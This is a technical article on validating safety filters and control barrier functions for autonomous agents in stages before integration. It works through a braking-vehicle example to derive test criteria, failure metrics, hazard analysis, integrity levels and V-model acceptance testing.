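# Staged validation of safety filters before they are integrated into autonomous agents

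## What a safety filter is and why it is tested on its own

A safety filter is a small component between an autonomous agent and the equipment it controls. The filter checks each action before the equipment executes it, passes the safe ones, and alters or replaces those that would lead to harm. Engineers have built such filters for cars, aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms. Aerospace engineers mostly call the technique "run time assurance", while control theorists tend to use the term "safety filter".

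The plant is the physical system that the actions control, such as a vehicle. The nominal controller is whatever proposes the actions. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, lists hand-designed controllers, learned controllers and people as examples. The filter takes in the plant's current state and the proposed action, and returns the action that reaches the actuators. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), the filter's first priority is to keep the plant within its safety constraints, and its second is to stay as close to the proposed action as those constraints allow. The filter can be tested without the agent because this description doesn't depend on how the nominal controller works inside.

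### The parts of a filter

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) introduced the now common description of a filter as having three parts. The monitor checks whether the proposed action keeps the plant safe, usually by computing a single number, a safety margin, from the state and sometimes the action, as *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes. The backup controller is a control rule that can keep the plant safe on its own, for example by braking fully. The intervention rule determines what reaches the actuators when the monitor flags an action.

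The simplest intervention rule lets proposed actions pass until the plant reaches the edge of safety, then switches to the backup controller. This rule intervenes as late as possible, but if the nominal controller keeps pushing the plant toward the edge, control can flip back and forth many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues note that this flipping, called chattering, wears out actuators and makes for an unpleasant ride. The alternative is to search for the safe action closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother corrections.

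The switch keeps the plant safe if the plant starts in a state from which the backup controller works and the filter rejects every action that would lead to a state from which that controller would fail, because the backup controller is then always available. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies the same three parts to AI systems that interact with people, adds that this argument holds for any backup controller, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether that controller will succeed. This matters for testing because a weak backup controller makes the filter restrictive, while an error in the monitor can make it unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues describe one school that heavily verifies the backup controller, monitor and switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup controller, because the filter simulates the controller's manoeuvre before relying on it and keeps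 the last safe trajectory in reserve.

### A vehicle that does not brake

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) uses an example simple enough to work out by hand. A vehicle travels in a straight line at 6 m/s toward an obstacle 8 m away and can brake at up to 5 m/s². The nominal controller never brakes, representing a learned controller that does not react to the hazard. Without a filter, the vehicle hits the obstacle after 1.3 seconds, still travelling at 6 m/s.

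Under full braking, the vehicle takes 1.2 seconds to stop from 6 m/s. Its average speed over that time is 3 m/s, so it covers 3.6 m. In general, the stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the maximum braking. The vehicle starts 8 m away, so it has 4.4 m to spare. At 3 m/s it would need 0.9 m to stop, but at 9 m/s it would need 8.1 m, and no filter could prevent the collision.

This defines two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which the vehicle has not hit the obstacle. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the vehicle can still stop in time. With distance to the obstacle on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical, the border of the safe set is a curve that starts at the origin and passes through 3 m/s at 0.9 m, 6 m/s at 3.6 m and about 8.9 m/s at 8 m. Safe states lie on or below the curve. In states above it, the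 vehicle has not yet hit the obstacle but can no longer avoid it. For example, a vehicle doing 6 m/s at a distance of 2 m still hits the obstacle at 4 m/s under full braking. According to Wabersich and colleagues, the basic difficulty of the field is that an unsafe action often causes no violation until it is too late to prevent one. A monitor that checks only whether a collision is happening now therefore cannot prevent it.

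The filter has to keep the vehicle inside the safe set. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. Hobbs and colleagues stress that this property depends on both the plant and its controller. The vehicle's safe set is forward invariant under full braking but not under the nominal controller, which lets the vehicle coast out of the set after 0.73 seconds. A valid filter makes the set forward invariant whatever the nominal controller outputs.

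### The control barrier function condition

Checking forward invariance directly would mean reasoning about every possible future. A control barrier function (CBF) replaces that with a condition on the present moment. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. For the vehicle, a natural choice is the distance to spare:

h = d − v²/(2b)

where d is the distance to the obstacle. At the start h is 4.4 m, and on the border of the safe set it is zero. A theorem that Nagumo published in 1942 says, for well-behaved h, that the set is forward invariant exactly when h does not fall at the border. The CBF condition extends this requirement to the interior, by limiting how fast h may fall anywhere in the set. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, state it in this form:

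sup over u in U of ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)), for every x in the safe set

Here x is the state, u an action, U the set of actions the actuators permit, and f(x, u) the rate at which the state changes under that action. The product ∇h·f is the rate at which h changes. The function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0, and α(h) is the fastest rate at which h may fall. The supremum means that each state needs only one permitted action that keeps h within this limit. Hess and colleagues use α(h) = 2h, so h may fall at up to 8.8 m/s with 4.4 m to spare, at up to 2 m/s with 1 m to spare, and not at all with nothing to spare.

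Given such an h, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where u_nom is the proposed action. If the proposed action already meets the condition, the solution is that action, unchanged. Otherwise the solution is the nearest permitted action that does meet it. When the action enters the plant's equations linearly and the limits on it are linear too, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that ordinary solvers handle in real time.

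For the vehicle the constraint comes down to one line. While it moves toward the obstacle, its acceleration a must satisfy

a ≤ −b + 2bh/v

At the start the right-hand side is about +2.3 m/s², so coasting passes. It reaches zero 6.6 m before the obstacle, with 3 m to spare, and the filter then starts to brake, gently at first. A switching filter on the same safe set does nothing until 3.6 m before the obstacle, then brakes as hard as it can. Both prevent the collision. By a strict count, though, the CBF filter's early corrections are unneeded interventions (changes to safe actions), because coasting was still safe at 6.6 m. Whoever specifies a filter therefore has to choose between smooth behaviour and a low count of unneeded interventions.

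Wang and colleagues point out that the optimisation problem always has a solution when h is a valid CBF and the plant is inside the safe set. Yu explains in *Safety-Critical Control for Robots* that a CBF controller can drive a system back into the safe set after noise has pushed it out. This works only if some permitted action satisfies the filter's constraints. The braking vehicle has no such action once h is negative, because the constraint then requires more than maximum braking. This situation is called infeasibility, and a test plan has to cover it because real sensors and roads can put the vehicle there even when the mathematics is correct.

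The hard part is finding h. Wang and colleagues say that no universal method exists, and that different valid CBFs for the same plant give different safe sets, often much smaller than the largest possible one. Other filters, based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, instead compute the largest safe set numerically, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Predictive filters search at each step for a short trajectory that begins close to the proposed action and ends in a small set that the designers have already shown to be safe.

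### The case for separate testing

The agent is usually the part of the system least suited to testing. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that run on large pretrained models, including models that turn images and instructions directly into motor actions, and notes that new weights for such a model need validation before release. Test results for the agent therefore start to lose their value at the next update. The braking filter, by contrast, is a single inequality that a reviewer can read in full, and it needs to change only when the vehicle, the hazard or the operating conditions change.

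Testing the agent exhaustively is also impractical in an open environment, which Hess and colleagues define as one that includes situations nobody anticipated at design time. Such an environment cannot be completely specified, and its dangerous situations are rare and highly varied. They cite estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of test miles before a developer could show a commonly required level of safety. Learned controllers make this harder still because training data are sparsest at the edges of the operating domain, the world changes after the data are collected, and people cannot easily follow the model's internal logic.

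A filter avoids much of this because its safety claim covers every action the nominal controller might propose. A tester can use a script that always demands full acceleration instead of waiting for an agent to make a rare mistake. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verifying the filter gets no harder as the nominal controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when that controller changes. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) presents the same separation between filter and controller as a way to isolate a system's unverified components.

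A safety filter is also one more component that can fail. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) observes that hand-over logic between redundant systems introduces its own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms tends to neglect. This is a reason to test the filter carefully, and perhaps also a reason not to add one lightly. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing, but they leave open by how much, and warn that certifying a safe set can take as much work as validating the control function it protects. The argument that a filter is easier to validate because it is small seems strongest for plants with few state variables, like the vehicle, and weaker as their number grows.

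Some properties also depend on the agent, so testing the filter alone cannot settle them. How often the filter intervenes, and whether a switching filter chatters, depend on how often the nominal controller pushes the system toward the border of the safe region. Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter should raise confidence in a system whose nominal controller already deserves some, not replace that confidence.

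The most important limit is that a filter covers only the hazards written into its safe set. The braking filter does not protect a cyclist who comes from the side, and it does not prevent the car behind from running into the vehicle, which could happen when the vehicle brakes hard. The numbers in the safe set matter as much as the hazards. If the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 6 m to stop from 6 m/s. A switching filter designed for a dry road still does not brake until the obstacle is 3.6 m away, so the vehicle hits it at about 3.8 m/s. The filter's proof remains correct for a dry road but does not apply to a wet one. Hess and colleagues therefore leave two tasks outside the filter. These are identifying the hazards and defining the operating domain, which is the set of conditions under which the filter's claims are meant to hold. Their analysis also assumes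 that the vehicle's state is measured perfectly, which no real sensor can do.

### Verification, validation and the order of the stages

These limits are why engineers separate verification from validation, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday language. Verification checks that a component meets its specification, and validation checks that both serve the real need. Hobbs and colleagues phrase verification as "Did we build the system right?" and validation as "Did we build the right system?"

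The vehicle example shows how a filter can pass verification but fail validation. The formula for h squares the speed, so h doesn't depend on the direction of travel. A vehicle that reverses away from the obstacle at 6 m/s, starting 1 m from it, gets h = −2.6 m and counts as unsafe, although it is in no danger. This causes no problem in Hess and colleagues' example, where the vehicle only moves forward. Hobbs and colleagues treat nearly the same problem but add a separate case for a vehicle that is standing still or moving away, in which h is the distance to the obstacle. A program that correctly computes the formula without this case would pass verification against it, even though the formula wrongly classifies some reversing vehicles as unsafe.

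A staged validation works through both questions in an order that puts cheap and harmless tests before costly and dangerous ones:

1. The team writes success criteria that a test can show the filter to meet or miss, together with the operating domain in which they apply.
2. It divides the work into stages, for which established engineering standards offer models, and sets stage gates between them: decision points with criteria fixed in advance.
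3. It checks the filter by proof and calculation, including whether the chosen h really is a valid CBF.
4. It runs the filter in simulation without the agent, against proposed actions that the testers choose to be difficult.
5. It moves to hardware, starting with hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the real computer that runs the filter is connected to a simulated plant.
6. It connects the filter to the agent, at first in observe-only operation, where the filter runs on live data and the team records its decisions without enforcing them.

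## Writing the success criteria

A filter can fail a test only if someone has written down beforehand what counts as failure. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for a verification plan that states the required result of every test case. The plan must also justify that the cases cover the safety requirements, the operating domain and the rare situations with the worst consequences. A team can justify this only after deciding what the filter is for and where it will run.

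### What the specification has to contain

For a minimal filter, seven entries make a test possible:

- One named hazard, such as hitting a stationary obstacle ahead. When a filter guards against several hazards at once, a failed run may not show which protection failed.
- The safe set, as a formula with its numbers filled in, so that a tester can compute from any recorded state whether the plant was inside it.
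- The operating domain, with a range for each condition. A collision on ice counts against the filter only if the domain includes ice.
- The inputs and outputs, with units, ranges and update rates.
- The timing, meaning the longest the filter may take between a sensor reading and the resulting action.
- The behaviour on bad or missing input, including a missing proposed action.
- The assumptions of use, which are conditions the surrounding system must meet for the test results to apply. For the braking filter, one of these is that the brakes really deliver 5 m/s².

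The entries affect one another, so a team cannot fill them in separately. In an example with invented figures, the braking vehicle is travelling at 6 m/s, its distance sensor may read 0.2 m too long, its speed sensor may read 0.1 m/s too low, and the filter may take 50 ms to respond. The speed error makes the computed stopping distance 0.12 m too short. If the controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the 50 ms, the vehicle covers 0.30 m and gains enough speed to need another 0.18 m to stop. With the distance error, the total is 0.8 m. A filter designed to stop the vehicle right at the obstacle could therefore let it hit the obstacle even though every assumption held. The target stopping point has to be further back, say 1 m short of the obstacle, and whoever later allows a slower response or buys a cheaper sensor has to revisit that margin.

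### The measures and how to compute them

The most basic measure is how often the plant leaves the safe set. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which evaluates a filter around a learned controller, computes it as the fraction of control steps with h < 0. By this measure, a vehicle that spends the last half second of an hour's drive outside the safe set and then crashes scores only 0.014%, so for hazards like collisions it is better to count the runs that contain any violation. The tester should also compute h from independent reference instruments, because a sensor that overestimates distance would otherwise cause the same error in both the filter and the test report. A criterion of zero violations needs a small numerical tolerance. In *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026),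 the worst solution missed the CBF condition by 5.63 × 10⁻¹², an amount consistent with rounding.

A count of violations does not distinguish a near miss from a serious crash, so the tester also records the depth of the violation, which is the lowest value of h in the run. For the braking vehicle, a negative h gives an impact speed of √(2b·|h|) under full braking, so a vehicle with h = −0.1 m hits the obstacle at 1 m/s and one with h = −1.6 m hits it at 4 m/s. When h stays positive, its lowest value shows how much margin was left.

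Interventions take more work to judge. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* counts the steps at which the filter changed the action by more than a set tolerance, but that count includes both necessary and unnecessary corrections. To separate them, the tester has to check whether each action was safe before the filter changed it. For the vehicle, this means simulating one control cycle of the proposed action followed by full braking. If the simulated vehicle stops in time, the intervention was unnecessary.

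Under this strict rule, the CBF filter's early braking counts against it. When the controller is coasting, the filter begins to brake once h has fallen to v/2. Coasting reduces h by v metres per second, so at any speed the filter begins half a second before the last moment at which full braking would be enough. A criterion that tolerates interventions up to one second early would allow the smooth braking that the designers wanted and still fail a filter that brakes for obstacles far down the road.

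The size of the change to the action is a separate measure and can be computed in several ways. *Finite-Step Algorithms* uses the length of the vector between the proposed and corrected actions, and notes that this measures intervention, not safety. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) points out that a conventional CBF filter minimises the current change without considering later corrections, and proposes accounting for the total over time.

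The formula used to score a filter's changes can decide which filter looks better. With a controller that only coasts, both the switching filter and the CBF filter remove all 6 m/s of speed, so their changes add up to the same total. The peak change is 5 m/s² for the switching filter and about 4 m/s² for the CBF filter. If the tester squares the changes before adding them up, the switching filter scores 30 and the CBF filter about 20. For a vehicle with passengers, the peak is probably the figure to limit.

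Infeasibility is easy to overlook because designers often add a slack variable, which lets the solver relax the safety constraint when no permitted action satisfies it. The solver then always returns an answer, and the log looks normal unless it includes the slack. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters* therefore reports the fraction of steps with slack above zero. Testers also have to provoke infeasibility, because a low rate in ordinary runs does not show that the filter can handle it. *Finite-Step Algorithms* did this with a benchmark of 2,560 random problems, 640 of which were constructed to have no solution. For each problem, the benchmark compared the value the constraint required with the highest value the actuators could reach. For the braking vehicle, whose constraint has no solution once h is negative, a tester can provoke infeasibility by starting a run 2 m from the obstacle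 at 6 m/s.

For response time, the worst case matters most, measured on the real computer from sensor reading to action. A single cycle that arrives 100 ms late adds 0.6 m to the braking vehicle's stopping distance, even if the average is good. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires a bound on execution time that fits within the sampling period, and its experiments include an electric drive with a period of only 150 microseconds. Published timings often fall short of this standard. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) reports average solver times and cautions that those for its predictive controllers exclude other delays in a real implementation. *Finite-Step Algorithms* warns that its runtimes, measured in MATLAB, do not guarantee a worst-case time on hardware.

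The last measure is behaviour after a fault. The tester injects a fault and records how long the filter takes to reach its fallback action, whether the plant stays safe meanwhile, whether the filter reports the fault, and what it takes to resume normal operation. The choice of fault matters because a frozen distance reading looks plausible and is therefore more dangerous than a blank one, which is easy to detect. If the reading sticks at 8 m while the vehicle coasts at 6 m/s, the filter keeps computing h = 4.4 m and never brakes. A range check won't catch this, but comparing the reading with the speed will, because the distance should fall by 0.6 m in 100 ms, which is more than a sensor error of ±0.2 m can explain.

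### Why violations alone are not enough

A filter that ignores its inputs and always commands full braking beats the working filter on every safety measure, and only the measures of intervention show that it is useless. With this filter, the vehicle from the earlier example stops after 3.6 m and stays there, committing no violations. Full braking reduces the remaining distance and the stopping distance at the same rate, so h stays at 4.4 m throughout, a wider margin than any useful filter would keep. Because the filter solves no optimization problem, it never encounters infeasibility and responds almost instantly. A frozen sensor does not affect it.

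The criteria therefore need some runs in which the correct behaviour is to do nothing, and some measure of whether the agent still completes its task. An experiment in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters* shows why the second is useful. A learned controller balancing a pole on a moving cart scored 88.5 on the task without a filter and violated the constraint in 23% of steps. With the filter, it scored 88.6 and had no violations. The task score shows that the filter didn't achieve safety by halting the cart, which the violation rate alone couldn't show. Penalising violations during training worked worse, with a score of 54.4 and violations in about 22% of steps. These figures are averages over only three training runs each. Filters can also affect the task more than this one did. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, they generally raised the safety rate, but their effect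 on task performance varied between controllers.

### From a hazard analysis to the criteria

Hazard analysis makes the search systematic, whereas a team that only lists what it can think of will probably miss something. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies hazard analysis to almost exactly this kind of component. It analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A CBF-type filter prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside the test range, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

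The analysis starts from five unacceptable losses: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. From these the team derived six hazards, each with a matching safety constraint. For example, the hazard "aircraft violates minimum separation" gives the constraint that the aircraft shall satisfy minimum separation. Two of the other hazards cover a filter that intervenes too much. One is a manoeuvre aggressive enough to hurt the pilot or overload the airframe, which the team adapted from the "do no harm" requirement of the automatic ground collision avoidance system. The other is failure to carry out the planned operations, which would happen if the filter blocked every action.

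Next the team drew a diagram of every control signal in the system and asked whether each signal could cause harm if a component sent it in the wrong situation, failed to send it, sent it too early or too late, or kept sending it for too long or too short a time. For each "yes", the team described a scenario that could lead to the error and derived a requirement from that scenario. This produced 16 requirements for the filter's output signal. The table lists five of them, with the counterpart for the braking filter in the last column.

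| What goes wrong | Cause | Requirement for the aircraft | Counterpart for the braking filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter sends an unsafe command | Faulty position report | Check inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits; alert the pilot | Compare distance with speed; brake if they disagree |
| Filter sends an unsafe command | No command from the neural network | Use the network's last command | Check the last proposed action, for a limited time |
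| Filter sends its command late | Computation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of the slot | Set a maximum response time |
| Filter sends no safe command | None exists | Alert the pilot | Brake fully and report infeasibility |
| Filter sends no safe command | Someone switches the filter back on when the aircraft has already broken a limit | Warn the crew before they switch it on | Block activation while h is negative |

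The flight-test conditions in the same analysis amount to an operating domain. Two aircraft fly in formation by day, in good visibility and within set altitudes, with no other traffic nearby except a camera plane. If conditions fall outside these limits, the human pilots take over. The filter does not account for jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so the analysis makes the safety pilot responsible for watching for it. This assumption of use would no longer hold if the same filter later flew without a pilot. The planned test objectives cover collision avoidance first, then the range boundary, and then both together.

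Hazard analysis does not supply the thresholds. Several of the requirements use words like "reasonable", and one is that the filter "shall only activate when necessary", which nobody can test until someone defines "necessary". Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues call the requirements early-stage work and leave several values to the design process, including the acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms and the filter's operating frequency.

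### How much failure is acceptable

The thresholds should follow from the harm that people are willing to accept. For road vehicles, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a team first picks a benchmark, such as accident statistics for the target market or the accepted criteria of a comparable system. The team then derives an acceptance criterion for the harm in question and turns it into validation targets. The criterion might be a maximum crash rate for each severity class, an example given in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) also describes splitting the overall criterion into measurable targets for each scenario class. ISO 21448 permits qualitative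 criteria too, though *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that the standard heavily promotes quantitative ones.

Hess and colleagues give a formula that connects such a criterion to the filter:

A_H = P_S|C · P_C|E · P_E|HB · R_HB

R_HB is the rate of hazardous behaviour. P_E|HB is the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event, P_C|E is the probability that the event is not brought under control, and P_S|C is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. The team has to show that the product of these four terms stays below the accepted level A_H. The table shows the calculation for the braking vehicle. All the numbers are invented, including the accepted level of one severe injury in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

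| Factor | In the example | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of hazardous behaviour | Controller fails to brake for an obstacle | 0.001 per hour | 0.001 per hour |
| Probability of a critical event | Vehicle is on course to hit the obstacle | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of loss of control | Nothing prevents the collision | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Probability of severe harm | Collision injures someone severely | 0.2 | 0.2 |
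| Product | Severe injuries | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 10⁻⁷ per hour |

The filter lowers the third factor. Without it, other protection, perhaps a person who grabs the brake, averts half of the collisions. To reduce the product a hundredfold, the filter may fail in at most 1 critical event in 100, provided that the other protection still works half the time when the filter fails. The team can test the filter against this threshold. Hess and colleagues note that in theory the filter reduces this factor to zero. In practice it can only lower it, because the team knows the disturbances, the sensor errors and the plant only approximately.

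The other factors can also change. A filter that brakes too late to prevent a collision still lowers the impact speed, and therefore the probability of severe harm. The rate of hazardous behaviour depends on the agent, so an update that makes the agent behave hazardously ten times as often raises the risk tenfold, even if the filter works as before. The criteria should therefore state, as an assumption of use, the highest rate of hazardous behaviour for which the filter's threshold holds.

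The formula also covers unneeded interventions, as hazardous behaviour of the filter itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the filter brakes hard for no reason once in 1,000 hours, that another car is close behind in 1 case in 10, that its driver fails to react in 1 of 10 such cases, and that 2% of the resulting collisions cause severe injury. The product is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is twice the accepted level even without counting missed obstacles. A limit on unneeded interventions can therefore be a safety criterion as well as a matter of comfort.

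Engineers in other industries state such thresholds as safety integrity levels (SILs), which come from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. The first column of numbers below comes from the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs and is for functions that have to act no more than once a year. The second is for functions that act more often or continuously, and comes from Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a summary of the related machinery standard that lists only levels 1 to 3.

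| Level | Probability of dangerous failure each time the function has to act | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | not listed |

In the invented example, a critical event occurs once in 10,000 hours, which is once a decade for a vehicle that runs 1,000 hours a year. The first column therefore applies, and a filter that fails in slightly fewer than 1 in 100 events falls in the SIL 2 band. If the agent drove toward obstacles every week, the second column would apply to the same filter.

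These bands are easy to misuse for a safety filter because Pilz's figures cover random hardware failures, such as a broken circuit. A filter designed for a dry road can fail on a wet one, however reliable its computer is. A team that quotes a SIL for the hardware has to show separately that the formula, the code and the assumptions are right.

### Criteria for the braking filter

The table below combines all of this for the braking vehicle, using illustrative thresholds throughout. The filter is designed to stop the vehicle 1 m short of the obstacle, but the tester computes h from the true distance to the obstacle itself.

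| Item | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The vehicle hits a stationary obstacle ahead in its lane |
| Safe set | h = d − v²/(2b) is zero or more, with b = 5 m/s² |
| Operating domain | Dry, level road; forward travel at up to 6 m/s; obstacle in view from at least 8 m |
| Inputs | Distance, speed and proposed acceleration, every 10 ms |
| Outputs | Acceleration between −5 and +3 m/s²; a status report |
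| Assumptions of use | Distance error at most 0.2 m; speed error at most 0.1 m/s; brakes deliver at least 5 m/s²; a separate limiter holds the speed to 6 m/s; the agent fails to brake for an obstacle at most once in 1,000 hours |
| Violations | None in any run, including runs in which a script always demands full acceleration |
| Depth | Lowest h in any run is at least 0.1 m |
| Failure rate to support | Fewer than 1 failure in 100 critical events |
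| Unneeded interventions, normal driving | When a scripted driver brakes at 2.5 m/s² and stops 2 m short, the filter changes at most 1 action in 1,000 |
| Unneeded interventions, coasting at 6 m/s | The filter first acts no more than 1 s before the last moment at which full braking would prevent a collision |
| Size of change | Peak braking of at most 4.5 m/s² when the controller coasts |
| Infeasibility | None with exact inputs; whenever it occurs, full braking and a report |
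| Response time | At most 50 ms from sensor reading to braking, in every cycle, on the final computer |
| Missing or implausible distance or speed | Full braking and a report within 100 ms, without a collision |
| Missing proposed action | The filter checks the last one for up to 100 ms, then brakes to a stop |
| After a fault | The vehicle stays stopped until an operator resets the filter; the filter cannot start while h is negative |

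Each row excludes some filter that the others would let through. The filter that always brakes fails the row on normal driving. The switching filter fails the row on size of change because it brakes at 5 m/s². A team that doesn't mind hard braking could delete that row and use this simpler filter, which would at least make the choice explicit. The table doesn't set the number of runs, which depends on the failure rate the tests have to support and how confident the team wants to be.

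Project documents often contain vaguer criteria than those in the table, such as "The filter shall keep the vehicle safe without interfering unnecessarily." Suppose that the vehicle coasts at 6 m/s, the filter starts to brake 11 m before the obstacle, and the vehicle stops smoothly 1 m short of it at a steady 1.8 m/s². This run passes the vague criterion. It would also pass if the filter had started to brake at 20 m, or so late that the vehicle stopped a hand's width away, because someone could always argue that the vehicle was safe and the braking necessary. Under the criteria in the table, the run fails. The last moment for full braking comes 3.6 m before the obstacle, so the filter acted 1.23 s early, and the limit is 1 s. If the team decides that the limit was too strict, it has to change the number in writing and explain why.

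## Dividing the validation into stages

No single test can check all of those criteria. A simulation can show that h stays positive when a script always demands full acceleration, but it can't show that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². Only thousands of hours of driving can show how often the agent fails to brake. Established engineering fields therefore divide validation into stages and limit what a team may conclude from each one.

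### The V-model

The V-model is the usual way to picture this division. As the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes it, engineers write requirements and designs down the left branch, build the system at the vertex, and verify and validate it up the right branch. Each level of the left branch divides the one above into smaller parts. Engineers put these parts back together on the right branch, testing each assembly against the specification at the same level on the left.

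ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, starts the left branch of the V with a hazard analysis that yields safety goals. According to *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a functional safety concept then describes how the system achieves these goals, and a technical safety concept turns that description into a system-level implementation. For the software, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists safety requirements, unit verification, integration and verification, and tests of the embedded software. A simplified V for the braking filter has four levels, and the table starts at the bottom because testing starts there.

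| Specification | Matching test | An error that this test can find |
|---|---|---|
| The function for h returns 4.4 m at a distance of 8 m and a speed of 6 m/s | Unit test | The code computes the stopping distance as v²/b |
| The software modules exchange distance in metres and speed in m/s | Integration test | One module expects km/h |
| The vehicle brakes within 50 ms of a sensor reading and stops 1 m short | System test | Brake pressure takes 200 ms to build up |
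| The vehicle hits no stationary obstacle where it works | Validation on site | The site has a ramp |

The unit test finds the first error because the faulty code returns 0.8 m. A pass shows only that the function matches its specification, not that the rest of the program passes it the right numbers. If the function is written for km/h and receives 6 m/s, it computes a stopping distance of 0.28 m instead of 3.6 m, even though both modules passed their unit tests. The slow brakes show up only when the software controls a real vehicle, which travels 1.2 m in 200 ms, more than the whole margin.

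The ramp exposes a different kind of error, a specification that does not fit the site. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity takes about 1 m/s² off the braking, and the stopping distance grows from 3.6 m to about 4.5 m. Every lower test gave the correct result because the specified operating domain covers only level road. When a test on the right branch fails, the team has to return to the specification at the same level and redo whatever depends on it. Fixing a wrong formula in one function takes an afternoon, but correcting the operating domain can mean revisiting the proof.

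Hawkins and colleagues ask for evidence at every level that the safety requirements for that level are met, and each requirement must be traceable to the level above. They also ask for a hazard analysis of the design at each level, because a design can meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous that none of them mentions. If the team changes the design in response, it repeats the analysis. The National Academies add that the people who verify and validate the system should not be those who wrote the requirements or built it. They suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, since good agreement between the teams suggests that the requirements are valid.

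### Parts built on assumptions

A filter's developers may not know which vehicle or agent it will serve. ISO 26262 has a procedure for this situation, called "safety element out of context", which suppliers of microcontrollers and operating systems use. The supplier makes assumptions about the safety requirements a future vehicle will place on the part and about the design around it, then develops and tests the part against those assumptions and hands them over in writing. The integrator, who builds the part into a vehicle, has to confirm each assumption. If one doesn't hold, the two sides analyse the effect and change the vehicle or the part, unless they can show that the mismatch is harmless.

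Suppose the integrator of the braking filter has a speed sensor that may read 0.3 m/s too low, whereas the supplier assumed 0.1 m/s. The computed stopping distance is then 0.35 m too short instead of 0.12 m. With the distance error and the response time included, the total rises from 0.8 m to 1.03 m, slightly more than the 1 m margin. The integrator can buy a better sensor, ask the supplier for a larger margin, or lower the speed limit to 5 m/s, which brings the total down to about 0.9 m.

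The supplier may conclude that the filter meets its requirements if the assumptions hold, but not that any vehicle is safe. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) report broad agreement among specialists at a seminar that safety is a property of a system, not a component, and therefore call a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction. The same objection applies to a filter advertised as safe.

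### Factory and site

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic shutdown systems that, for example, close a valve when the pressure gets too high. The relevant standard, IEC 61511, provides for two tests because it is dangerous to discover a programming error in a plant full of flammable gas.

The factory acceptance test takes place at the supplier's premises. Engineers feed simulated sensor signals to the logic solver, the computer that triggers a shutdown, and check its outputs against the safety requirements. If they change anything during the test, they have to analyse which safety functions the change affects and which tests to repeat.

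The site acceptance test, called safety validation in the standard, takes place after installation and before hazardous material enters the plant. It covers the whole chain from the real sensor to the real valve, including start-up, shutdown, loss of power and out-of-range sensor readings. The engineers also confirm that nobody has left a bypass in place, since a shutdown system that a technician switched off for calibration would otherwise pass every test without protecting the plant.

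A factory test can show whether the logic works, but not whether a valve sticks. For the braking filter, a bench test of the final computer corresponds to the factory test, and a drive toward a foam obstacle with the real sensors and brakes corresponds to the site test.

### Known and unknown scenarios

Both tests need a list of situations. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 is based on the premise that such a list is never complete. It sorts scenarios by whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to shrink the known and unknown hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

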